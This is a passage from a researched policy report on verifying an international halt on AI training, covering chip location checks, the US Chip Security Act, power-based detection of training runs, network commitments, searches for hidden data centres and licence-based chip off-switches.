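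### Stolen keys, relays and silent chips

The server measures the distance to whatever holds the key, so the method works only if the key stays inside the chip. If a smuggler extracts it, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur can answer every challenge correctly while the chip works in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by a "fingerprint" of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, their method recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but a registry would have to tell millions of chips apart.

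A simpler method is a relay, in which the smuggler leaves a computer in Kuala Lumpur that forwards each challenge to Shenzhen and passes back the signed reply. The message still has to travel to the real chip and back, so the relay fails if the time limit is tight, but it could pass if officials had allowed 30 milliseconds to avoid false alarms. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, which would cut the 25-millisecond round trip to about 17. An authority that wanted to be certain would calculate with that speed, and the 10-millisecond answer would then show only that the chip was within 1,500 km.

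The landmarks need protection too. If someone secretly moved a landmark server to Shenzhen, it would vouch for every smuggled chip in the city.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that smugglers can route location signals through other computers or disable them. Rerouting defeats systems that guess a location from an internet address, but it can only add to the delay that a ping measures. Disabling the signals is a more serious problem. Officials get no response from a smuggled chip that never connects to a landmark, but they also get none from broken chips, chips in storage and chips in secure data centres with no internet connection.

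Avellar also notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone installs them. Smugglers usually divert chips during shipping. A registry could help by setting a deadline for each new chip to answer its first challenge, but a chip that misses the deadline may already have been in China for weeks. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices among the chips in some risky shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

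### Five ways to check, compared

In autumn 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of which location checks would help enforce export controls. They assessed whether five kinds of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
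|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site and examine the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in chips for examination | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's equipment | No |
| Geolocation | Satellite signals, network connections or pings indicate where the chip is | Only the ping-based version |

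All the methods that failed were too insecure, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. As an example of weak security, Avellar says an owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the pictures.

To compare the two that passed, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The team recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, with inspections supplementing pings, especially to follow up suspicious cases. Avellar similarly suggests using pings first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

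Feldgoise says that ping-based checks have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost and risk would deter. He thinks no enforcement system could stop all smuggling, and that the aim should be to find and break up the large rings.

A halt requires stricter checking than export controls do. An export regime that catches most smugglers has done well, but during a halt a single undetected cluster of 29,000 chips could complete a forbidden run. An authority enforcing a halt might therefore pay for inspections that look like poor value in the CSET simulation, if they found clusters that pings would miss.

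### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters check where their chips end up. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and in June one of its sponsors, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered it as an addition to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would require every advanced AI chip that leaves the United States, or changes hands abroad, to have a "chip security mechanism". The Commerce Department could accept any of four kinds:

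- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips
- ping-based checks using trusted landmark servers
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips

Statements confirming that chips are still in place would suit a company like Microsoft, which runs its own data centres abroad. Relying on them makes sense for stopping smuggling, since Microsoft has little reason to give its chips to smugglers. They would be much less useful in a halt, because the company making the statement might want to keep training.

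The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The dates below assume that this happens at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends methods to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Rules take effect for exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on stronger methods | 2 years | December 2028 |
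| Commerce may require the stronger methods | 2 years after completing that assessment | December 2030 |

The text would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a registry of every exported chip, with its location and current user, and to make companies supply the information. It does not direct Commerce to require off switches or changes to hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

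The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more staff, costing $12 million through 2031. That may be enough to write rules and read companies' reports, but it would not pay for a large programme of inspections.

The bill is close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 8 December. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, lists the Chip Security Act among three export-control measures in it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) confirms that the defence bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and reports that the House could vote that week. The Senate would also have to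 pass the bill and the president sign it. Negotiators may have changed details of the June text.

### What critics and supporters say

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full study of technical feasibility before any mandate, and warned that the costs could be too high.

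Nvidia is a member of the association, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had said of the technical requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

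Foster wants the bill to pass and the association's members want to sell chips, so neither is neutral. Other evidence supports Foster on whether Nvidia could do it. Developers have demonstrated the method on the H100, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in. The association may still be right that nobody has tested the method on millions of chips from several designers, with owners trying to cheat. The June text partly meets the association's demand by requiring Commerce to study feasibility and cost before writing the rules.

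Hoefer objects that compliance would burden honest American companies while smugglers carried on smuggling, and that location systems would give hackers a new target. On the related worry about government surveillance, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies would hold the location data and would alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers' privacy, but an official trying to enforce a halt would have to ask each company for its data.

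Foreign customers might also distrust chips that report their location. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Transformer reports fears that buyers will turn to Huawei instead. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia in most of the world.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. A company that knows when inspectors are coming could move incriminating equipment out beforehand or borrow chips from another site to fill empty racks. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits as well as scheduled ones for this reason. Rehman, who has no legal training, may be reading the word too strictly, since Commerce could write random visits into its rules, though the bill doesn't require it to. The lack of a requirement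 matters most for data centres with no internet connection, where the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents audits as the alternative to pings.

Signed challenges would make borrowed chips easier to spot by showing that each belongs to another site. If neither site had an internet connection, inspectors would have to visit both on the same day.

Rehman also objects to the timetable. The 2025 version of the bill gave Commerce 180 days to require basic mechanisms, and the current one gives it a year. The committee's March version required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm. In Huizenga's June text, the rule "may" include this duty. Without such reports, BIS might never learn that a chip had stopped reporting its location.

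### What export tracking leaves out

For the purpose of a halt, the June text's biggest omission is that it does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips inside the United States. About 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are there. Congress could extend the same checks to these chips, which would be easier to inspect than chips abroad because American officials could visit with a warrant. But Congress would have to pass a separate law, and its sponsors could not justify it as a measure against smuggling to China.

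China makes some of its own AI chips, and American export rules can't be used to track them. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, but it could still be several hundred thousand H100-equivalents a year, enough for many training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Only China could register those chips, so other countries would have to rely on a treaty or intelligence to track them.

Checks designed to detect smuggling aren't meant to flag chips that are in China legally, but inspectors would need to find those chips too during an international halt. The United States has allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that these sales help Chinese companies make up their shortage of compute for training frontier models.

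A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. Hoefer gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which would pass its location check whether it was running an American company's cloud services or training a model for an intermediary linked to China.

Finally, the rules would apply only to chips exported or transferred after the rules take effect, probably at the end of 2027. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, the world will by then have about 130 million H100-equivalents, more than six times as many as at the end of 2025. Designers could send a software update to older chips that already contain a signing key, although owners with something to hide would not install it. Inspectors would have to check chips without a key in person, which they can do only at sites officials know about.

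## Checking what data centres are running

Suppose a registry lists 29,000 H100s at a data centre, and location checks confirm they are there. Their owner says they are serving a chatbot, but they could instead be partway through a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the same chips can do both.

Inspectors could usually tell what a data centre is running by reading the operator's code, data and model weights. But these are a developer's most valuable secrets, and some of the work may be military, so researchers have looked for checks that reveal less. The table starts with the checks that need the least access to the computing itself.

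| Method | What it can show | What the operator gives away | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are on site, and whether anyone moves or rewires them | Layout, equipment and staffing | Usable now |
| Power measurements | Whether the chips' electricity use looks like training | How busy the site is; sensors close to the chips reveal more | Tested in simulation and on single chips |
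| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups can't easily train one model together | The network's layout | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Logs and random re-runs | Whether the sampled work matches the operator's description | Code, data and weights, unless the re-runs happen somewhere neutral | Needs a place that both sides trust |
| Sealed devices on network cables | Whether the logs leave out data sent between chips | Little, if the place for checking is secure | Perhaps months to build, and years to install with everything they depend on |

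### Inspectors and cameras

Scher and Thiergart, who consider how two rival states could check on each other, think inspectors could start almost immediately with existing technology. The inspectors would count the chips, look for signs of tampering, audit the site's security and install cameras to make sure nobody removed chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that cameras can guard other verification equipment, and that inspectors should look for hidden rooms that might contain a second cluster.

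A rack of chips training a model looks the same as one running a chatbot. To tell them apart, inspectors could interview staff or ask to see the job schedule. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says governments could set up such checks comparatively quickly. However, it warns that they are too unreliable, and too risky for the host's security, to support an agreement on their own.

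A data centre is much easier to inspect when it is switched off, because inspectors only have to confirm that it stays off. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would allow data centres to be turned back on. David, a self-described non-expert, used AI heavily to write the overview.

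### Measuring power at the site's supply

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, then exchange their results, which takes less. They repeat this cycle about once a second. A chatbot service has no common cycle, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's main supply could pick out this rhythm. A real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks clog, so they used an algorithm from sonar that follows a tone as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter can be quite simple, as it only has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

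A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period is too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 such periods, so an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined evidence from successive periods before raising an alarm, which cut false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days.

They also tried eight ways for an operator to disguise training. Most failed or slowed the run badly. For example, inserting random pauses hid at most 24% of the five-minute periods, and at that setting training took 159% longer. The best disguise, varying the amount of work between exchanges, hid 73% of the periods, but the detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so the operator needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. If that figure held at a larger scale, a run that needed 29,000 H100s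 for 100 days would need about 56,000.

These results are encouraging, but they are based on a data centre's modelled electricity use, not on measurements at a real site. The researchers measured how burdensome the best disguise was on an AI model with only 30 million weights. They also identify a less burdensome evasion that they did not test, in which the operator installs batteries that discharge while the chips calculate and recharge while the chips exchange data. The meter would then record a steady load. Some operators may install such batteries anyway to protect the grid, so their presence would not prove cheating. To counter this evasion, inspectors could put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

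The method also can't distinguish a small training run from a large one. This is a problem if the halt allows training below a threshold, because permitted runs have a rhythm too. So does some inference, such as processing large batches of documents. Post-training may not look much like ordinary training. When a model is trained on maths problems, for example, much of the computing goes into generating trial answers, which is inference.

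To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors would want to know how much computing took place as well as what kind. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power reading allows. They find that power alone gives only a loose limit if the operator is trying to cheat, but the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the operator's declared work.

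### Measuring power at the chip

Sensors on individual chips pick up far more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and trained a classifier on the readings. It distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on types of model it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 88% when the operator mixed a light form of fine-tuning with other work. A further test for individual weight updates raised detection to at least 98%.

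*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect hidden training without a probe. It uses nine routine measurements that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Reading them once a second does not slow the chip. A classifier using these measurements was 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but only 43% accurate against the best disguise. The readings pass through the operator's own computers, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had altered them.

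Both classifiers learned from examples of AI training, and both did worse on disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used a detector that learned only what the permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this approach in 2024. They doubted that power readings would work against a determined state unless inspectors first had temporary access to record known examples.

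Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current from one H200 chip, which was permitted to run a small language model or sit idle. Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, some only five seconds long, among the inference. The detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

The false-alarm rate is still a serious problem at scale. If 29,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 79,000 a day. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms that started on many chips at once, which is what a large training run would cause. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on only one false alarm.

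An operator could also sabotage the reference recordings. When Kimpson added just 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. Leaving permitted work out of the recordings usually causes false alarms instead. When idle time was left out, for example, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

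Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recordings, and to spread them over several days because the readings drift. They should also run known training from time to time to check that the detector still works. This test has to resemble the training an operator would hide. In the sabotaged case, the detector still caught undisguised training, so an easy test would have given inspectors false confidence.

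The experiment covered one chip and one model. A commercial site runs many models under changing loads, and inspectors would have to record each kind of work. Detailed readings can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used magnetic signals from a chip to spy on the neural network running on it. A slow meter on the main supply reveals much less, so inspectors might reserve chip-level probes for sites they already suspected.

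### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors can also make large-scale training impractical. Chips that train one model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot sends and receives only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, keeping the links inside each group fast but making links to the outside too slow for training.

For a model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of 100 megabits per second would take about four and a half hours, whereas ordinary training makes an update about once a second. The same link could carry a chatbot's output, since even a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would need only 32 megabits per second.

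A group of 128 H100s can still train a model without outside help. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴. The DeepSeek-V3 fine-tuning example given earlier, which took two months on 16 H100s, would take about a week on 128. Slow links are therefore more useful under a high threshold than under a low one, and they don't prevent people from improving existing models.

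Developers have also learned to train with fewer exchanges. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing what it has learned. With the 100-megabit link, the groups could exchange full updates about 540 times in 100 days, and more often if they compressed the data. Nobody has published a test showing how good a frontier model trained that way would be. MIRI's draft treaty sets a much looser limit of 25 gigabits per second for an unregistered cluster, at which an update would take about a minute. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) finds that this limit would do little to hold back anyone breaking the treaty, except those using the smallest clusters.

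The main advantage of slow links is that inspectors don't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think operators could install them with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would check the cabling, and cameras would show whether anyone added a faster cable later. But jobs that need more than 128 closely linked chips, such as large scientific simulations, would slow down or stop.

### Logs and random re-runs

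Scher and Thiergart describe a system called compute accounting, which is similar to a bank audit. The data centre's operator logs what each chip did and when, and inspectors verify parts of the log by repeating the work and comparing the results. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors only need to repeat a sample of the work, just as an auditor looking for missing chips only needs to check a sample. Suppose the operator divides its log into equal segments, and 1% of them secretly belong to a forbidden run. The chance that *n* random checks all miss the run is 0.99ⁿ, so 300 checks again give a 95% chance of detection. If each segment is an hour's work on an eight-chip server, the 300 checks take 2,400 chip-hours, which costs $6,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour.

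For a 95% chance of detecting forbidden work, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by that work's share of the computing. On a site as large as Colossus 2, a 10²⁶ FLOP run spread over 100 days would use about 2% of the computing, so 150 checks would be enough. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would use about 0.02% and require about 15,000 checks, which would cost some $300,000, still a small sum for such a site.

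The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The log is complete. If the operator never recorded the forbidden segments, inspectors can't select them, and no number of checks will help.
- The operator can't change the log after learning which segments the inspectors have chosen.
- The inspectors choose at random, without the operator's influence.
- Repeating a forbidden segment always reveals it. If it does so only half the time, inspectors need about 600 checks instead of 300.

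A complete log is the hardest of these to guarantee. The owner of Colossus 2 could report 2% of its chips as broken or idle while using them for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. So the log has to account for idle time, and inspectors need separate evidence, such as power readings, that those chips were idle.

Re-runs also raise practical difficulties. Two runs of the same job can give slightly different results because chips may add numbers in a different order, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error. To repeat one server's part of a large job, they need the data it received from the other servers. They also have to notice when many apparently small jobs are successive parts of one large run, where each job might, for instance, start with the weights the previous one produced.

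Above all, re-runs require the operator to hand over code, data and weights. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors do the re-runs in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak this material, which they call "a tall order".

### The Oxford scheme

Harack and colleagues propose a way to make the logs harder to falsify and the checks less revealing. They deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can train efficiently across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work.

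The scheme relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from data. Anyone who later gets the data can repeat the calculation and check that the string matches. But nobody can recover the data from the string, or find different data that produces the same string. An operator can therefore give a rival government a commitment to its work without showing it the work.

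The version that uses network devices would work like this:

1. Both sides inspect a data centre and fit verification devices to its network. They confirm that no other connections exist, then keep the site under continuous monitoring.
2. Each device calculates commitments to the data that passes through it. The government doing the checking receives the commitments, while the data stays with the operator.
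3. The two sides build and guard a separate, neutral data centre together. The operator sends it the code, data and weights behind some of the commitments. For a large site, these would probably be a random sample.
4. Computers in the neutral data centre recalculate the commitments, to confirm that the operator has sent the real material.
5. The computers then check whether the work followed the rules. The checking government can add tests that it keeps secret from the operator.
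6. The checking government learns the result but never sees the operator's material.

The devices make it much harder to leave work out of the log. If 29,000 chips train one model together, the data they exchange passes through the devices and produces commitments. The operator would later have to explain that traffic with real data. A device can't record calculations that stay inside a single server, but a large training run needs more than one.

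The commitments could also come from the AI chips. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data private while the chip works on it and can prove which program the chip ran. Using this feature would avoid the wait for new devices. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues suggest using both the chips and the new devices, so that a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems.

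They favour separate devices over new features inside the chips partly because the devices are easier to trust. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A network device does a much simpler job, so rival countries could make it together in an older chip factory and test it themselves.

Harack and colleagues estimate that governments might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months of focused effort, and that the complete scheme would take a few years. They judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious work. They consider detecting and responding to a computing emergency harder, and only "maybe" verifiable after the same five years.

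These estimates depend on governments deciding to pay for the work, and the report leaves open many questions about the cost and difficulty of installing network devices at scale. The neutral data centre may be the larger obstacle, because it would hold secrets from every participating country and so be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. The report calls for more research on how to protect it.

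Scher and Thiergart also want a trusted data centre and say that most of the methods they examined need years of research. But they rely more on physical access to make up for missing technology, and on slow links, which need no neutral data centre. Their approach would be more useful to a government facing a halt next year, and the Oxford scheme to governments that have time to prepare and want to keep most AI work running.

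Some of the engineering is under way. Amodo Design, which supplied the H200 and current sensor for Kimpson's experiment, rents instrumented hardware to researchers. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) reported in August on a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

### Trade secrets and military sites

A company may accept inspections from its own government that it would refuse from a foreign one. Domestic inspectors can work under confidentiality laws that carry criminal penalties for leaks, and can visit with a warrant. International inspectors may come from countries with competing AI companies, and their rights would depend on the treaty.

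Inspectors could begin with the least revealing checks, such as a meter on the power supply and slow links between groups of chips, which expose no code. If those raised no concerns, inspectors might never need to see a company's weights. Harack and colleagues also suggest delaying some checks, since a training method may be less sensitive a few months after its use. But delays work better for agreements between patient rivals than in an emergency. For example, a training run on 29,000 H100s could finish within a three-month delay if the developer used 8-bit arithmetic.

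Military computing is harder to check because a government may not want to reveal where it is or how much there is. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that inspectors can visit the chips without seeing that equipment. They also want research on data centres built into shipping containers. Inspectors would examine and seal a container, and the military could then move it to a secret location with the monitoring equipment still inside.

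Exempting military sites would be simpler, but the exempt chips would have to be too few for a forbidden run.

### Finding undeclared data centres

None of these methods works on a site that inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for hidden data centres. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to detect, and that developers can split a training run among many sites, none of which has to look unusual. Chips are also closer to what the rule forbids, and their supply chain is narrow enough to watch. MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that many data centres don't train AI, so inspectors would waste time on them.

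Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres, which makes sense because no registry will be complete. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, calculates how well the United States could detect them using its electricity grid. The smallest cluster in the analysis is 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, it would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households.

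A cluster of this size would stand out on its own electricity meter because it runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In one sample of 796 buildings that drew at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six used power nearly as steadily as an AI cluster would, few enough for inspectors to visit.

Electricity companies have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at as many as 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro compared the power flowing into local lines with the total on customers' meters, and used the differences to locate the thefts. It eventually cut them by more than 80%.

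A careful developer would instead hide each cluster behind the meter of a large factory or office. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, and finds about 235,000 American sites that could hide 16 chips. But a large run needs many hosts, and inspectors only have to find one. The table shows how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding one within two years. In the worst case, developers hide their clusters only in much larger hosts.

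| Size of hidden run (FLOP) | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Using fewer, larger clusters doesn't necessarily help the developer. A single cluster of 2,048 chips could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in two years, but it would draw 3.3 megawatts. Fewer than 1,000 sites could hide that much power use, so about 330 inspections a year would be enough.

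Secrecy also becomes harder as the number of sites grows. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs a technician's visit about once a year. With 131 clusters, the developer has to rely on 131 hosts, and the electricians and internet companies that serve them, to keep quiet.

The calculation assumes that every inspection finds a cluster if one is there, and it leaves out off-grid sites that generate their own power. It also assumes that officials may use customers' electricity records, which is a sensitive matter. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers with high consumption, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. Parshall notes that American law gives businesses less protection from searches than homes, and that a 16-chip cluster would be very hard to power and cool in a home.

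A foreign government is unlikely to share its meter readings, and it could falsify any it did share. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using satellite and infrared images, along with records from the companies that supply data centres' other specialised equipment. These would be most useful for large sites. Parshall cites an estimate that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 5,000 H100s. A rival state could stay below that size by spreading 29,000 chips over half a dozen sites, so other countries would have to rely mainly on chip records, informants and the right to inspect suspicious buildings.

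## Building limits into the chips

Inspectors can shut down only the data centres they find, but a limit built into a chip would also apply at undeclared sites. Most current designs develop an idea from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report proposed that every powerful data-centre AI chip contain a security module, a well-protected circuit that would block the chip from working without an up-to-date operating licence.

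### How an operating licence works

An operating licence is a short digital message that lets one particular chip run for a limited time. It resembles the product key that unlocks paid software, except that it expires. The manufacturer or a regulator could issue it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the exchange of messages in detail. Combined with a chip registry, it would work like this:

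1. The security module generates a long random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority looks up the chip's owner and declared location in the registry.
3. If it approves, it signs a licence for that random number, using a secret key that never leaves its own computers.
4. The security module checks the signature with a matching public key built into the chip. It also checks that the licence is for the number it generated, so that the owner can't reuse an old licence. If both are correct, the chip runs.
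5. Before the licence expires, the module generates a new number and the process starts again.

The authority imposes a halt by ceasing to sign licences. It doesn't have to send the chips an "off" signal, which an owner could block by unplugging the network cable. Petrie compares the design to a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can deliver a licence on a memory stick.

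An owner might tamper with a chip's clock, so Petrie's design counts operations instead of days. Each licence adds to the chip's allowance, each operation uses some of it, and switching the chip off resets the allowance to zero. An owner could make a licence last twice as long by running the chip at half speed. The authority would have to ration licences, or owners who expected a halt could stockpile them.

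### How quickly the chips would stop

Suppose each licence lasts 30 days, chips renew only when their licences expire, and the expiry dates are evenly spread. Once the authority stops signing new licences, one-thirtieth of the chips stop working each day, so half stop within 15 days and all within 30.

The chips run for another 15 days on average, so a developer with a million H100s could still perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as the largest known training run. A site the size of Colossus 2 could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run before a tenth of its chips had stopped.

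Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but they would make every user more dependent on the authority's servers. A server failure would have the same effect on a chip as a halt, because in both cases no new licence would arrive.

| Licence length | Half the chips stop within | All stop within | Chips that a two-day server failure would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | All |
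| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 29% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 7% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 2% |

Chips could instead renew halfway through each licence. With 30-day licences, a server failure of up to 15 days would then stop no chips. But a halt would also take 15 days to stop the first chips, about 22 days to stop half of them, and 30 days to stop them all.

Hackers who kept the licensing servers offline could stop the chips that hospitals and banks rely on. Petrie therefore recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently, so the authority would need to keep copies in several places.

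Slowing the chips would do less harm than stopping them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip falls back to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. At that speed, 29,000 H100s would need about 27 years to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Colossus 2 would need only about 200 days, so the largest sites would need a stricter limit or a complete stop.

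Even one-day licences are too slow for many emergency shutdowns. A government would do better to rely on data-centre staff for those shutdowns, and use licences against operators who refuse to obey or have hidden their chips.

### Limits that leave some work running

A chip that loses its licence can no longer serve a chatbot or forecast the weather. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) instead propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop only training above a compute threshold. The system would combine limits in the chips with a chip registry, customer checks by cloud companies, and controls on exports and production. They concede that parts of the system are not ready. The table includes their summary of how much research each kind of chip limit needs, based on estimates from 2024.

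| Limit | Effect | Main weakness | Research needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence in firmware (the chip's built-in software) | Stops or slows a chip when the licence expires | Tampering and forged licences | Within a year |
| Cap on communication | Keeps chips from working together in large clusters | Training methods that exchange less data | Under a year for data-centre equipment, longer for chips |
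| Cap on total computation | Stops a run at a set number of FLOP | Splitting the run into smaller jobs | Several years |
| Model locking | Encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can run the model | The developer can still misuse the model | 1–5 years |

**Caps on communication.** In 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on limiting a chip's communication with chips outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte per second. At that speed, sending a full update of the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example would take over three minutes. The cap would work like slow links in a data centre, except that inspectors wouldn't have to guard the cables. But developers could still exchange about 43,000 full updates in 100 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that such caps will remain useful, since Google DeepMind has shown that developers can train comparable models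 with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

**Caps on total computation.** A developer can evade a limit on each chip by using more chips. A 10²⁶ FLOP run on 29,000 chips uses about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip. If each chip could perform only 10²¹ FLOP, the developer could spread the run over 100,000 chips. To prevent this, the computation used to train a model has to be counted across all the chips involved. In a design that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, each chip passes on its results with a signed receipt recording how much computation went into them. Adding up the receipts, back to the initial random weights, gives the total for the model.

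**Inference-only chips.** A government might want chips that could run approved models but not train new ones. Companies already sell chips designed mainly for inference, but they do so to save money rather than to prevent training. The restriction is hard to build because training and inference rely on the same multiplications, so the chip would have to detect what the multiplications were for. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token and inference about two, because training also has to work out how to adjust the weights. Even a restriction that blocked all training computations might miss much of post-training, since a large part of post-training is inference.

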